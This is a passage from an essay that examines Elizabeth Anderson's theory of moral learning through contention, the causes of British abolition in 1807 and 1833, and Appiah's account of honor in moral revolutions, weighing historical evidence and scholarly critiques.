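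William Lloyd Garrison, the white editor of the abolitionist newspaper *The Liberator*, shows how such a correction could work. He at first supported colonization, a plan to send free black Americans to Africa. Some three thousand black Philadelphians had met in 1817 and rejected it. Garrison got to know black opponents of the plan, learned from them that he had misjudged what the people concerned could accept, and changed his mind. In 1832 he published a book against colonization that reprinted page after page of resolutions from black opponents' meetings.

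This supports what Anderson says about testimony, but nobody had to disrupt Garrison's life to make him listen. He already wanted to help, and most of his newspaper's early subscribers were black, so he had practical reasons to take their views seriously. His case suggests that disruption is necessary only when the powerful can ignore the oppressed without losing anything.

### Military service

Proslavery writers said that black people were incapable of freedom, and slavery produced much of their evidence. Owners kept most slaves illiterate and then blamed the illiteracy on inferior minds. Anderson points out that slave states would hardly have needed laws against teaching black people to read if black people had been unable to learn. She calls it objectification when a dominant group confines people to servile roles and then cites their servility as proof that they belong there. No argument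 could supply evidence that black people were capable of freedom, because owners controlled the conditions under which anyone could produce it.

The war took away some of that control. About 180,000 black men, most of them former slaves, served in the Union army. Anderson argues that their service showed whites that they were competent and fit for freedom. Charles Dana, who observed the western campaigns for the War Department, later recalled that officers who had sneered at the idea of black soldiers came to support it after the battle of Milliken's Bend in June 1863.

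In January 1865 some Confederates wanted to arm slaves, and Howell Cobb, a general from Georgia, wrote to the secretary of war to oppose them. He warned that if slaves made good soldiers, "our whole theory of slavery is wrong". He then said they would not make good soldiers, although black regiments had been fighting the Confederacy for about two years. Cobb accepted that good black soldiers would disprove the theory but refused to look at the evidence that they existed, much as Anderson's theory of bias would lead one to expect.

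Courage in battle doesn't show that someone is entitled to freedom. White men didn't have to fight before they could own their own labor, and a timid person has as much right not to be a slave as a brave one. Military service refuted a false excuse for slavery, and it should not have been needed for more than that. But people may come to treat rights as a reward for service. In his last public speech, Lincoln said he would prefer to give the vote to black men who were "very intelligent" and to those who had been soldiers, which left out most black men and every woman. Anderson writes that the oppressed must show their "worthiness" for the rights they demand. She is right about what a prejudiced public needed to see, but her claim would be a poor account of who has rights.

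Actions can also be ambiguous evidence. White Southerners treated the Haitian Revolution as proof that emancipation would lead to massacre. Anderson replies that the constitution of Toussaint Louverture, the revolution's leading general, guaranteed equality before the law, and that France began a war of extermination. She also says that Jean-Jacques Dessalines, the first ruler of independent Haiti, refused to wage a race war and recognized white women, Germans and Poles as citizens. This is too generous to Dessalines, who in early 1804 ordered a massacre that killed several thousand of the French people still in the country. The killings followed a French campaign of mass murder and do not justify slavery, but they meant that some of what slaveholders said about the revolution was true.

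### Did resistance change minds or only behavior?

A slaveholder forced by soldiers to free his slaves may not have learned anything. Anderson accepts this about the South, where she says abolition came before white people's moral beliefs changed. The war destroyed the Confederacy's ability to enforce slavery, and the Thirteenth Amendment and the occupying troops prevented slavery from returning. White Southerners accepted the result grudgingly and only later came to agree with it.

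Her claim about moral learning mainly concerns white Northerners. They had to be won over before slavery could end, and few of them stood to lose any slaves. She thinks fugitives and their allies reached them through moral feelings such as sympathy, which an ideology can block but not abolish. As evidence that these feelings come before ideology, she cites research in which babies who couldn't yet talk showed concern for others in distress.

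The arrest of Anthony Burns illustrates what she means. Burns had escaped from Virginia to Boston, where federal officers seized him in May 1854. A crowd tried but failed to free him, and troops marched him to the harbor past thousands of angry onlookers. Amos Lawrence, a rich merchant whose family fortune came from cotton textiles, wrote that he and his friends had gone to bed as conservatives and "waked up stark mad Abolitionists". They had known for years that slavery depended on force, but now they had seen that force used in their own city.

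But Lawrence had other reasons to be angry. That same week, President Franklin Pierce signed the Kansas–Nebraska Act, which opened new western territory to slavery, and many Northerners saw it as a plot by slaveholders to dominate the country. Anderson herself notes that antislavery activists broadened their coalition by stressing slavery's threat to free workers and republican government. A white farmer who opposed slavery to avoid competing with slave labor had joined the right side without learning much about what he owed to slaves.

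Disruption can also work through self-interest in other cases. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Anderson says that Northern companies pressed their Southern department stores to desegregate because television pictures of police violence were bad for business. This sounds more like compliance than moral discovery.

Anderson's best answer is that disruption stops the powerful from carrying on as usual and makes them reason about what to do next, while testimony and deeds persuade them by giving them something true to reason about. On this view, people often comply first and come to believe later. This is plausible for the younger white Southerners who grew up without slaves and had less to defend. But it is still a hypothesis about the order of events, and to confirm it historians would have to trace what particular people thought before, during and after a disruption.

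### Does refusal show that a rule is unjust?

Dabney's example of the murderer on the gallows is a difficulty for Anderson too. Prisoners escape when they can, yet few people conclude from this that all prisons are unjust. She therefore needs to explain why a slave's resistance is better evidence of injustice than a prisoner's.

Her claims about facts give her an answer. Proslavery writers offered three reasons for overriding the slaves' wishes: contentment, incapacity and the danger of emancipation. Flight counted against the first and military service against the second. The third looked weaker when emancipation came to the South and the freed people did not begin a race war. Without these reasons, only force explains why slaves obeyed. Slaves' actions could refute excuses that the Golden Rule could not.

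The slaveholders' own refusal is a harder problem. If mass refusal and reliance on force show that a rule is unjust, emancipation also appears unjust. White Southerners rejected it in enormous numbers and fought for four years to prevent it, and an army had to impose it on them.

Anderson's wording of the test helps here because it condemns a regime that would *lose its support* without coercion or falsehood. After federal troops stopped protecting the last Reconstruction governments in 1877, white Southerners did not bring back the legal ownership of human beings. They did impose segregation and forced convict labor, and they used violence to keep black people from voting, so they had not accepted black people as equals. Much of their resistance had also rested on false beliefs about slaves, and Anderson treats a refusal that depends on falsehoods as weak evidence.

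She can also appeal to reciprocity, which she says most defenders of slavery accepted as part of justice. Slaves refused a rule that gave other people complete power over them. Slaveholders refused to give up that power, though none of them would have agreed to be subject to it. This is a good reason to give the two refusals different weight, but it is a moral reason and does not follow from the number of people who object. Refusal shows that a rule needs a justification it may not have, and people still have to judge the justifications its defenders offer.

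### The comparison with blind trials

Like Anderson, Moody-Adams regards protest as a way of finding things out. In *Making Space for Justice*, she describes progressive social movements as "wellsprings of constructive moral inquiry". Anderson goes further and compares contention with a standard method in medicine, the double-blind trial. Some patients get a drug and others get a placebo, and neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know which is which. Patients and doctors may hope that the drug works, but this hope can't affect the results if they don't know who took it. Researchers trust such a trial more than an ordinary doctor's impressions because it blocks a known source of error, although its result may still be false.

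Anderson makes the same limited claim for moral inquiry. Privilege and power are known sources of bias, so a conclusion that people reach after using techniques to counteract that bias deserves more confidence than one they reach without them, though she told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that such a conclusion isn't "necessarily true". This helps with the worry about judging the past by present beliefs, because people can check whether a procedure reduces bias before they know which conclusion it will favor. Anderson treats bias reduction as one of two ways to discover better norms. The other is experiments in living, in which people try a rule out in practice.

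The comparison is imperfect. Blinding keeps information from people who have a stake in the result, whereas contention brings in more people with a stake, who know which result they want. It is closer to a court that had heard only the defendant and now hears the plaintiff. That is a large improvement, but the plaintiff can also be mistaken, and whether victims see an injustice more clearly than others is a separate dispute. Medical researchers can also measure bias by comparing blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatment. Historians can't measure the effect of contention this way, because they can't rerun the nineteenth century without it.

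Armed strength also affects who wins a political struggle, but not whether a drug works. Turner's men, who lost in 1831, had as good a case against slavery as the Union's black regiments, who won in 1865. Anderson acknowledges this difficulty in her 2014 interview, where she says that social movements are not progressive in themselves, even as ways of learning, and proposes asking whether a movement is "speaking truth to power". The University of Bath's summary of her lecture also notes that movements can be reactionary.

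Answering that question requires an independent way to tell who holds power, since secessionists also described themselves as victims of Northern tyranny. One way is to look at who can hold others accountable. White Southerners in 1860 could vote, sue, publish and sit in Congress, while the people they enslaved could do none of these things, and Southern courts would not let them testify against a white person.

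## How much did the enslaved contribute to British abolition?

Anthony Burns's arrest changed minds in Boston partly because Bostonians witnessed it. Most of the people Britons enslaved lived an ocean away from the voters and legislators who would decide their future, so British abolition is a harder test for Anderson's theory than the American case. She addresses it in her 2014 Lindley Lecture at the University of Kansas.

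In a passage Tam quotes from the lecture, Anderson gives social movements three tasks: informing the powerful and the public of the harm that existing rules do to the less powerful, showing the worth and commitment of the people making the claims, and exposing everyone to experiences that stir the conscience. Tam agrees that the abolitionist movement was pivotal in Britain, but finds that the enslaved, whose participation matters most to Anderson's theory, were largely missing from it. Tam calls the campaign at best "a representation of slaves rather than a contention by slaves". The founders, the petitioners and the families who gave up slave-grown sugar and rum were overwhelmingly white Britons.

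The movement's best-known emblem fits this description. Josiah Wedgwood's pottery firm produced it in 1787, and it showed a kneeling slave asking, "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" White abolitionists chose both the posture and the words. Brown says that none of the leading abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves. He allows that the Philadelphia Quaker Anthony Benezet may be a partial exception, though Benezet did not write down what enslaved people told him.

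Tam considers the objection that this argument overlooks black resistance across the empire. Tam answers that enslaved people had rebelled throughout history, so rebellion can't explain a breakthrough between 1787 and 1807. Understanding Slavery's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* puts the number of planned rebellions in British colonies at about seventy between 1649 and 1833. Something that happened in nearly every generation can't by itself explain a sudden change, although it may have new effects once conditions elsewhere change.

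Tam also points out that black abolitionists were a small minority of the movement and did not always share its aims. Ottobah Cugoano, who had been enslaved in Grenada, called himself an African and demanded the end of slavery, while the London committee opposed only the slave trade. But Tam holds Anderson to a standard of *equal* participation, which hardly any movement of subordinated people could meet, and even a few witnesses can correct the public's views if they know something most people don't.

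Another difficulty for Anderson is that the British public's moral views may not have needed correcting. Tam argues that most Britons already thought slavery evil and went along with it because their fellow citizens did. Anderson acknowledges that defenders of the trade in Parliament tended to avoid questions of justice and talk about national wealth. Her opening example, John Newton, is also uncertain evidence, since some historians think he had changed his mind before the movement began and only spoke publicly against the trade in 1788.

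### Why the movement began when it did

If neither rebellion nor moral disapproval was new in 1787, something else must explain the timing, and in *Moral Capital* (2006) Brown argues that it was the American Revolution. Colonists who objected to Parliament's taxes found that appealing to British rights failed, because those rights included the sovereignty of Parliament. They appealed to natural rights instead, and Benezet and other Quakers asked about the natural rights of the people the colonists owned. British writers also mocked slaveholders who demanded liberty.

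Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the politicians and polemicists who traded these accusations were not committed to ending slavery, but that they made slavery look like a choice for which particular people could be blamed. If owning slaves was shameful, opposing slavery reflected well on a person or a nation. This credit is the "moral capital" of Brown's title, and people could use it to advance other causes. Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* gives the examples of evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable and Quakers who wanted to strengthen their identity as a denomination.

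Most Britons also gave up little to earn this credit, because few of them owned slaves. Brown remarks that signatures would have been easy to collect in Nottingham.

Brown thinks a British antislavery movement was very unlikely to arise. Once it existed, he thinks, a law against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely, because activists could keep trying until the politics turned in their favor. He gives much of the credit to Thomas Clarkson, who was the first to imagine a national campaign and worked on it for twenty years. Brown concedes that nobody can prove what would have happened without the movement. He bases his case on how long people had held antislavery ideas without acting on them, and on the lack of any sign that slave traders or slaveholding societies were ready to stop voluntarily.

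In this account, a quarrel among free people gave slavery its political importance. But enslaved people supplied some of the material for that quarrel by escaping. James Somerset's case reached Lord Mansfield only because Somerset had run away from his owner, who recaptured him and put him on a ship bound for Jamaica. During the American war, thousands of people escaped to the British lines, and in 1783 the British commander in New York, Guy Carleton, refused George Washington's demand to hand them back. Anyone who wanted to contrast British liberty with American slavery could point to these cases.

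### What Equiano and Prince could show

Olaudah Equiano influenced the abolition campaign before it had a committee. In March 1783 he brought Granville Sharp a report about the slave ship *Zong*, whose crew had thrown more than 130 Africans overboard and whose owners were claiming insurance for them. Sharp spent months publicising the killings, which became one of the abolitionists' most notorious examples.

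Equiano's autobiography went through nine editions between 1789 and 1794, and he toured Britain and Ireland to sell it. He financed the book by subscription and printed the subscribers' names, so historians know that the Prince of Wales and several bishops and members of Parliament paid for copies in advance. Historians can't show that the book changed anyone's vote. The first wave of petitions against the slave trade came in 1788, a year before the book appeared. The much larger wave of 1792 came while Equiano was touring, but Clarkson and dozens of local committees were also campaigning. Equiano died ten years before Parliament abolished the trade.

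People who had never been enslaved could supply much of the information the campaign needed. Clarkson collected his evidence about conditions on the ships, including how many captives died, mainly from white sailors and surgeons, whom Parliament was more willing to believe. But only Africans such as Equiano and Cugoano could show by their own example what an African could do. Tam accepts that their books helped to refute claims that black people were naturally slavish or incapable, which is Anderson's second task. Cugoano had less success in changing the movement's aims, since British abolitionists did not campaign for complete emancipation until more than forty years after his book appeared.

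Mary Prince's *History* appeared in 1831, during that campaign. Prince was born into slavery in Bermuda, and her last owners brought her from Antigua to London in 1828. She walked out of their house and went to the Anti-Slavery Society. She was free in England, but her owner refused to sell her freedom, so she would be a slave again if she went home to her husband in Antigua. She dictated her story to Susanna Strickland, a young writer. Thomas Pringle, the society's secretary, edited and published it.

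Prince could answer the claim that slaves were content more directly than any white campaigner, because she had been a slave herself. She said that she knew what slaves felt, and that anyone who claimed they did not want to be free was either ignorant or lying. Her book went through three editions in its first year. Defenders of slavery attacked her character in *Blackwood's Magazine*, a leading Tory monthly, which suggests they thought the book could harm their cause. The dispute led to two libel cases in 1833.

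But her testimony reached the public through people who doubted it would be enough on its own. Pringle added pages of supporting evidence, and his wife and other women examined Prince's scarred back so they could vouch for the scars in print. Her case supports both Tam and Anderson, because white campaigners controlled how the public heard Prince, but she still told readers something they could not have known from their own lives. Historians can document the book's editions, reviews and lawsuits, but as with Equiano's book, they cannot count the people it persuaded.

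### What the Haitian Revolution did to British opinion

The revolt in Saint-Domingue was far more disruptive than any book, so on Anderson's theory it should have had a greater effect. News of it reached London in the autumn of 1791, just as abolitionists were gathering petitions, and their opponents blamed them for encouraging the rebels. By April 1792 the House of Commons had received more than five hundred petitions. It voted that month by 230 to 85 to end the slave trade, but only after the minister Henry Dundas had persuaded it to add the word "gradually". The House of Lords then let the measure lapse.

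The campaign collapsed soon afterwards. Wyman-McCarthy attributes this to a conservative backlash against the French Revolution, which made any popular movement look dangerous. The news from Saint-Domingue added to the alarm. The British government first responded by trying to conquer the colony and preserve slavery there. From 1793 to 1798 it lost well over ten thousand soldiers, most of them to yellow fever, and Britain's leaders learned that enslaved people could defeat a European army.

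By 1804 the Haitian Revolution had helped the abolitionists in two ways. It had ruined Britain's greatest competitor in sugar, so giving up the slave trade seemed less likely to give France an advantage. Abolitionists could also argue that planters risked another rebellion if they kept importing captives from Africa. Members of Parliament on both sides cited Haiti in their speeches, which makes its overall effect on the vote very hard to calculate.

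Brown attributes the success of 1807 to a change of government. William Pitt died in January 1806, and a coalition under Lord Grenville and Charles James Fox took office. Both had long supported abolition, though that was not why they came to power, and it was one of the few things their divided ministry could agree on. The ministry lasted about a year. In February 1807, the bill passed its main vote in the Commons by 283 to 16. Fear of another Haiti is at best a small part of the explanation for so large a majority.

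### Which Britons mobilised

Another account of the movement leaves out the colonies almost entirely. In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) argue that industrialisation gave power to people who had little money invested in slavery and whose values inclined them to oppose it. Once manufacturers had mobilised, joining became easier for other middle-class people who shared their views.

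They first tested this on 12,124 antislavery petitions sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833, which they assigned to about nine thousand parishes in England and Wales. No yearly figures for local industry exist, so they estimated its growth in two ways. One estimate combined the share of a parish lying over coal with the growth of national coal consumption, and the other combined the number of water mills a parish had in the fifteenth century with the growth of industrial output. They then compared each parish with itself over time. Petitions grew about 19 percent more in parishes with the most coal than in those with none, and about 21 percent more in those with the most mills than in those with none.

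Old mills might mark places that were already rich, so Figueroa and Fouka used the slope of the land and the flow of water to predict where a mill could have stood. The estimated effect of industry was then roughly twenty times larger. They offer several explanations, including errors in the medieval records, but a gap this wide is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its size.

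An 1806 petition from Manchester survives with 2,348 signatures, and local historians have found the occupations of 281 signers. Manufacturers were the largest group, and they tended to sign on earlier sheets than people in other occupations. But the occupations come from trade directories, which usually listed people in business and left out their workers, so the sample overstates the share of employers.

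In the main analysis, 25 of the 546 members of Parliament had industrial interests. In 1833 they were 36 percentage points more likely than other members to vote at least once with the antislavery side, and 27 points more likely after Figueroa and Fouka allowed for party, religion, slave ownership and the character of the constituency. Members with ties to slave ownership were 21 points less likely. Industrialists also used more words about harm and fairness in their speeches, even in debates unrelated to slavery, which suggests they held broader humanitarian values.

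These results strengthen Tam's objection, since the main organisers of the pressure on Parliament were prosperous white Britons. They also qualify Anderson's account of bias. Manufacturers had less to lose from abolition than planters did, so they would listen without enslaved people first disrupting their lives.

But Figueroa and Fouka did not test whether revolts mattered, and their main comparison could not have detected a national effect because it removes whatever happened to every parish in the same year. If the news from Jamaica in 1832 doubled the number of petitions everywhere, that increase would not show up in the estimate. The paper explains why Manchester petitioned more than a farming village did, but not why both petitioned so much more in 1833 than in 1823.

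### The Jamaican rebellion and the votes of 1832 and 1833

The Jamaican rebellion of December 1831 began with a fire on the Kensington estate, in the west of the island. King's Collections' *Uprising in Jamaica* puts the number of rebels at about 50,000, though other estimates are less than half that. The rebels killed about fourteen white people. Troops and militia killed around two hundred rebels, and the authorities executed more than three hundred others. Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817–32*, calls the rebellion "the immediate cause" of Parliament's vote to abolish slavery.

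The rebels and the British campaigners had already influenced each other. *The Jamaica Slave Rebellion of 1831* (1968) lists rumours of emancipation among the causes of the revolt, along with economic hardship and religious ideas drawn from the mission churches. *Uprising*, a chapter on Jamaica in these years, describes slaveholders who predicted that campaigning in Britain would set off a rebellion. They were partly right, because enslaved Jamaicans who heard that powerful people in Britain were on their side had more reason to think a revolt could succeed.

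Earlier rebellions had embarrassed the abolitionists. After a revolt in Barbados in 1816, opponents blamed Wilberforce's plan to register slaves, and he retreated. A larger revolt in Demerara, now part of Guyana, in 1823 also embarrassed them at first, until the missionary John Smith died in prison there under sentence of death and became a martyr in Britain. By 1832 abolitionists had a national campaign for immediate emancipation and could present a rebellion as proof that slavery was unsafe as well as wrong.

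White Jamaicans helped the abolitionist cause by taking revenge on the missionaries. Mobs destroyed Baptist and Methodist chapels, and the authorities arrested William Knibb, a Baptist minister, who then sailed to England and spent two years speaking for immediate emancipation. Haigh (2020) concludes that Knibb's tour and the news of the persecution were major factors in rousing evangelicals during the last stage of the campaign. The enslaved had forced the crisis, but they influenced many churchgoers indirectly, through a white minister's account of the suffering of white ministers.

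The rebellion was not enough to win over the old House of Commons, and the emancipation act passed only after an election had changed the House's membership. News of the rebellion reached London in February 1832. In May Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had succeeded Wilberforce as the abolitionists' leader in the Commons, asked the House to support immediate emancipation and pressed ministers on what they would do if the slaves rose everywhere. He lost by 162 votes to 90, according to the encyclopedia entry *Abolition of Slavery*. The next month the Reform Act abolished many small constituencies that rich patrons had controlled and gave seats to industrial towns. In the election that followed, abolitionists pressed candidates to pledge to end slavery, and Figueroa and Fouka count at least 130 elected members who had done so.

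In *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, a working draft, Leon-Ablan (2024) tries to measure the effect of the revolts directly. The act's second reading passed unopposed, so he used seven earlier votes on compensation and apprenticeship that the antislavery side lost and for which the names of its voters survive. He counted how many residents of each of 192 English and Welsh boroughs owned slaves in colonies that had seen a large revolt since 1823. Boroughs with more such owners were more likely to have an MP who voted with the antislavery side. Adding up these differences, he attributes between 37 and 43 of the boroughs' votes to the revolts.

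His explanation is that revolts destroyed property, raised the cost of security and lowered the price of slaves. He argues that owners in Britain therefore began to prefer a government payment to an asset they could hardly sell, and pressured their local members of Parliament. Leon-Ablan found that slave prices in Jamaica did fall after a large revolt.

The revolts may well have moved votes, but forty is too exact a number for this evidence, for two reasons. First, in the votes Leon-Ablan used, the antislavery side wanted owners to receive *less*, either in money or in years of unpaid labor, so an owner who hoped for a generous payment had no reason to push his MP towards that side. Second, the comparison between colonies is weaker than it looks. Leon-Ablan finds no statistically significant effect for owners in Barbados, Antigua and St Vincent, which had no large revolts in those years,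 and treats this as support for his theory. But the estimate for St Vincent is slightly larger than the one for Jamaica, and falls short of significance only because it is less precise.

### What survives for 1807 and for 1833

Anderson is right that a mass movement was essential in 1807, but there is only modest support for her claim that it succeeded because enslaved people took part in it and corrected the bias of the powerful. Equiano and a few others supplied facts, and their abilities were evidence against racist excuses. Runaways such as Somerset created legal and political openings. The largest revolt of the period had mixed effects. But a quarrel within the British Empire made the slave trade a political issue, mostly white activists organised against it, and a friendly ministry got the act through.

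Her claim holds up much better for 1833. A rebellion of tens of thousands showed that slavery would be costly and bloody to maintain, gave the campaign its most effective speaker, and helped to bring emancipation forward. King's Collections' *Emancipation* lists the Jamaican revolt, public opinion, the Reform Act and the election that followed as the combined causes of the 1833 act, and the sequence of events supports that view better than any single-cause explanation. Brown's argument about timing applies to rebellion too, because after seventy revolts or plots, the rebels of 1831 had a national movement in Britain that could use what they did.

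The rebellion, however, mostly put pressure on people rather than changing their moral views. A merchant who gave up on slavery because his slaves had lost their value had learned that it was risky, and most of the people who signed petitions in 1833 had probably disapproved of slavery already. The Jamaican planters, whose bias Anderson's theory is meant to explain, responded to the rebellion with executions and chapel burnings.

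The terms of the act also show how little say the enslaved had in the decision. Leon-Ablan notes that the government invited the West India lobby, which represented the owners, to help draft the legislation. The owners received compensation worth about 5 percent of Britain's yearly national income, and the people they had enslaved received nothing. Ministers first proposed twelve years of apprenticeship, and Parliament settled on six for field workers. On 1 August 1834, the day the act took effect, apprentices in Trinidad gathered outside the governor's house and shouted that they would not serve six years.

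## Did honor do what moral argument could not?

If most of the petitioners of 1833 already disapproved of slavery, something other than a new belief must have moved them to act. Appiah's answer comes from studying moral revolutions, his term for large changes in moral life over a short time. *How Moral Revolutions Happen (They Had A Nightmare)* (Holbo, 2013) quotes the preface of *The Honor Code*, where Appiah recalls studying the end of dueling, footbinding and Atlantic slavery. He noticed that in all three cases people had known good arguments against the practice well before they gave it up. To his surprise, ideas about honor also played a central part each time.

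### How an honor code works

If honor is an entitlement to respect under some code, a person with a sense of honor wants to deserve respect, not just receive it. Appiah's example for Big Think is Bernie Madoff, the American financier who ran an enormous fraud. Madoff was widely respected because he gave to charities and sat on their boards, but he had no right to that respect because the money he gave wasn't his.

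Fischer (2011), in a review of *Honor Code*, sets out the rest of the theory. People who acknowledge the same code make up an "honor world", but the code's demands on them depend on who they are. In nineteenth-century Britain it called on gentlemen, but not ladies or peasants, to duel. People earn competitive honor by excelling, as Achilles did in battle, and can have more or less of it. Peer honor belongs to everyone of a certain standing, such as gentlemen, but they can lose it by behaving badly enough. Nations and classes have honor too, so a citizen can feel ashamed of something the government did.

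Honor can require people to do what morality forbids. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *In Defence of Honour*, Appiah calls honor a competing normative system, a separate source of claims about what people ought to do. He uses this to explain why good arguments fail. A man may accept that an act is wrong and still feel he can't refuse without disgrace. Once the honor code changes, he no longer has to choose between honor and morality, and his moral belief can affect what he does.

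The old arguments still matter on this theory. In his lecture *The Life of Honor*, Appiah (2012) points out that contempt shames people only when they accept the standard behind it, and that standard is sometimes moral. A Briton who saw nothing wrong with the slave trade had no reason to be ashamed of it. So on Appiah's account, moral argument supplies the standard and honor gets people to live up to it.

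### Dueling and footbinding

English gentlemen went on dueling for about three centuries, although the law and the church condemned it. Dueling was also irrational, since the better shot might be the man in the wrong. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, challenged the Earl of Winchilsea for publicly accusing him of dishonesty. Wellington missed, and Winchilsea fired into the air. By the middle of the century, the custom had died out in England.

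Appiah argues that dueling declined because it no longer marked a man as a gentleman. Businessmen and officials were replacing the aristocracy at the center of public life, and men of lower rank had begun to duel. Francis Bacon had predicted in 1614 that men of birth would give up the practice once barber-surgeons and butchers adopted it. In 1859 the Liberal politician Richard Cobden recalled that dueling became infamous among the upper classes after some linen drapers' assistants tried it.

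Footbinding lasted nearly a thousand years in China. Upper-class families crushed their young daughters' feet to keep them tiny, and the custom spread unevenly to poorer families. Critics objected to the children's pain within a couple of centuries of its start. After repeated defeats by Western powers and Japan, some of China's scholar-officials came to see footbinding as a national disgrace. One of them, Kang Youwei, told the emperor in 1898 that nothing exposed China to so much ridicule.

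Davis's review in The New York Review of Books repeats Appiah's figures for a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Beijing, where 99 percent of women had bound feet in 1889, 94 percent in 1899 and none in 1919. The last figure presumably describes girls who had reached the usual age for binding, since women whose feet were already deformed could not have recovered.

National shame helps explain why reformers wanted to end footbinding, but it does not fully explain why village parents went along so quickly. A mother who did not bind her daughter's feet risked leaving the girl without a husband, whatever foreigners thought of China. Parents needed to know that other families would accept unbound brides for their sons. Once enough families did, binding a girl's feet gained her nothing, and within a generation it had become a disadvantage.

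It is also debatable whether Kang was defending honor at all. In *The Honor Code by Kwame Anthony Appiah*, Krause (2011) objects that Appiah's examples often show only a concern for reputation, whereas honor also requires self-respect and a code of principle. In his lecture, Appiah answers that Kang accepted the standard by which foreigners judged China, and himself thought footbinding pointlessly cruel. Kang's appeal to the throne contains evidence for both views. He begins and ends it with foreign ridicule, but he also says that footbinding harms parents' love for their children.

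### Three routes from honor to abolition

Appiah connects honor with British abolition in three ways. The first is national honor, which the quarrel with the American colonies had put at stake. Davis adds that Napoleon later helped the British abolitionists by restoring slavery and the slave trade, which let Britain claim moral superiority over France when it abolished its own trade during a war.

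The second is civic pride. In Appiah's account, the new industrial towns of the Midlands and the north competed to send Parliament the earliest or the largest petition. Davis suspects some readers will doubt how central honor was to this competition. Huzzey, in *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*, finds that in Plymouth the campaign grew through a growing variety of religious, political, cultural and economic institutions. A chapel or a trade association could collect signatures without trying to outdo another town.

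Appiah's third and most original proposal is that slavery threatened the honor of British workers. It associated hard physical labor with a despised class of people at a time when these workers were coming to take pride in their work. They could not accept that labor was dishonorable without accepting that they were too. *Unshackling a great notion* (Reisz, 2010), an interview with Appiah, reports that many of these workers opposed plantation slavery even though they were racist.

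Davis puts the number of signatures in the final months of the campaign at 1.5 million and treats them as a sign of this new sense of honor among workers. A periodical of the time, digitised by the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition, counted nearly 1.25 million petitioners against colonial slavery. By either count, many of the signers had no vote, since the United Kingdom had only about 800,000 voters after the Reform Act.

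The totals are weaker evidence about motives. The periodical's average of only 263 names per petition implies more than four thousand separate petitions, which looks more like the work of congregations and villages than of a few rival cities. The Liberator's *Anti-Slavery Petitions in England* (1833) describes a single petition from 179,000 women, which Buxton presented to the Commons in May 1833. Pride in manual labor might explain why some of those women signed, but the campaign also appealed to them with accounts of flogged women and separated families.

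The timing is also a problem. In his 2012 lecture, Appiah places the workers' opposition in the middle of the century and connects it with the American Civil War. He thinks it helped keep Britain from supporting the South, but the war began nearly thirty years after Parliament voted to end slavery in Britain's own colonies. Historians also dispute how widely workers in the 1860s shared this opposition. Mary Ellison found considerable support for the Confederacy in the Lancashire cotton towns, where the war had cut off the supply of cotton and closed the mills.

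### What Davis thinks the theory leaves out

Davis had reason to welcome a theory like Appiah's. In 1944 the Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued that Britain abolished slavery because it no longer paid. Later historians, among them Seymour Drescher, refuted this, but few of them wanted to go back to crediting virtue alone, since the politicians who abolished slavery also tolerated child labor in mines and mills. Davis thinks honor partly explains abolition.

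One critic's main complaint is that Kwame Anthony Appiah attributes too much to honor alone. The strongest version of Appiah's claim, on his website, is that practices end "only when they come into conflict with honor". Appiah was more cautious in The Philosophers' Magazine, where he allowed that he might be "slightly overstating the case" because other philosophers had ignored honor altogether.

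Davis also argues that as honor changed, so did religion and the case against slavery. Quakers and then Methodists taught people to see slavery as a sin, and a new culture of compassion made cruelty harder to tolerate. Wilberforce concluded that God had presented slavery as a target for a crusade that would revive Christianity. He appealed to national honor, but he also told his country that it needed humility, which is hard to reconcile with an appeal to pride.

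Appiah also overlooks earlier reformers. Before 1787, British charities had organised to improve prisons and asylums, set up hospitals and care for infants abandoned in the streets of London. Supporters of the radical politician John Wilkes had flooded Parliament with petitions. These precedents bear on Appiah's puzzle of how passive disapproval became action, because people who disliked the slave trade in 1787 had a method to copy that their grandparents had lacked. Experience of organising doesn't explain why reformers chose slavery as their next cause, but the quarrel with America may. Honor could therefore have helped put slavery on the agenda even if it contributed little to the later campaign.

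A Marxist review in International Socialism rejects the theory more completely and attributes Appiah's moral revolutions to social revolutions that were happening at the same time. That is hard to deny for the duel, since Appiah himself says the code changed because the aristocracy was losing power. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, by Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, describes the philosopher Cecilie Eriksen's opposing view that moral revolutions have such varied causes that no one factor, or small set of factors, will explain them in general. The writers the paper surveys do agree with Appiah that rational argument alone has never been enough.

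### Is honor really separate from morality?

Fischer finds a tension in Appiah's theory. Appiah says that honor and morality are separate systems, but also that the wrongness of slavery was essential to the argument that it shamed Britain. If the two systems are fully separate, it is unclear why an act's wrongness should make it shameful. Fischer suspects that honor and morality are closer than Appiah allows, at least for the person concerned, because it is hard to believe sincerely that an act is both wrong and honorable.

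In *Honor and Moral Revolution* (2016), Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell accept Appiah's history but argue that honor is itself a moral emotion, a form of what philosophers call recognition respect. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person, such as a judge's authority or a stranger's capacity to suffer. It differs from the admiration we might feel for a great tennis player. They add that honor in this sense can either help or hinder moral progress.

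They also think that honor can work through reasoning. In their account, British workers already believed slavery was wrong, and the pressure to be consistent led them to protest against American slavery as an affront to their own honor. One can spell out the reasoning like this:

1. My work entitles me to respect.
2. Slavery treats people who do such work as beneath respect.
3. So I can't demand respect for myself and put up with slavery.

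Reasoning this way doesn't require a new moral belief. If Kumar and Campbell are right, honor gave the workers a reason to apply what they already believed, so they are a poor example of honor succeeding where reasoning failed.

But a worker could also escape the inconsistency by deciding that labor is honorable when free white men do it and degrading when slaves do. Many white workers in the United States took roughly this view. In July 1863 white mobs in New York, many of them Irish laborers angry about conscription, lynched black residents and burned down an orphanage for black children. As with reflective equilibrium, workers could become consistent either by distinguishing themselves from slaves or by siding with them. British workers could side with slaves more easily, since hardly any of them expected to compete with freed people for jobs.

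### Tam: reasoning as a nation

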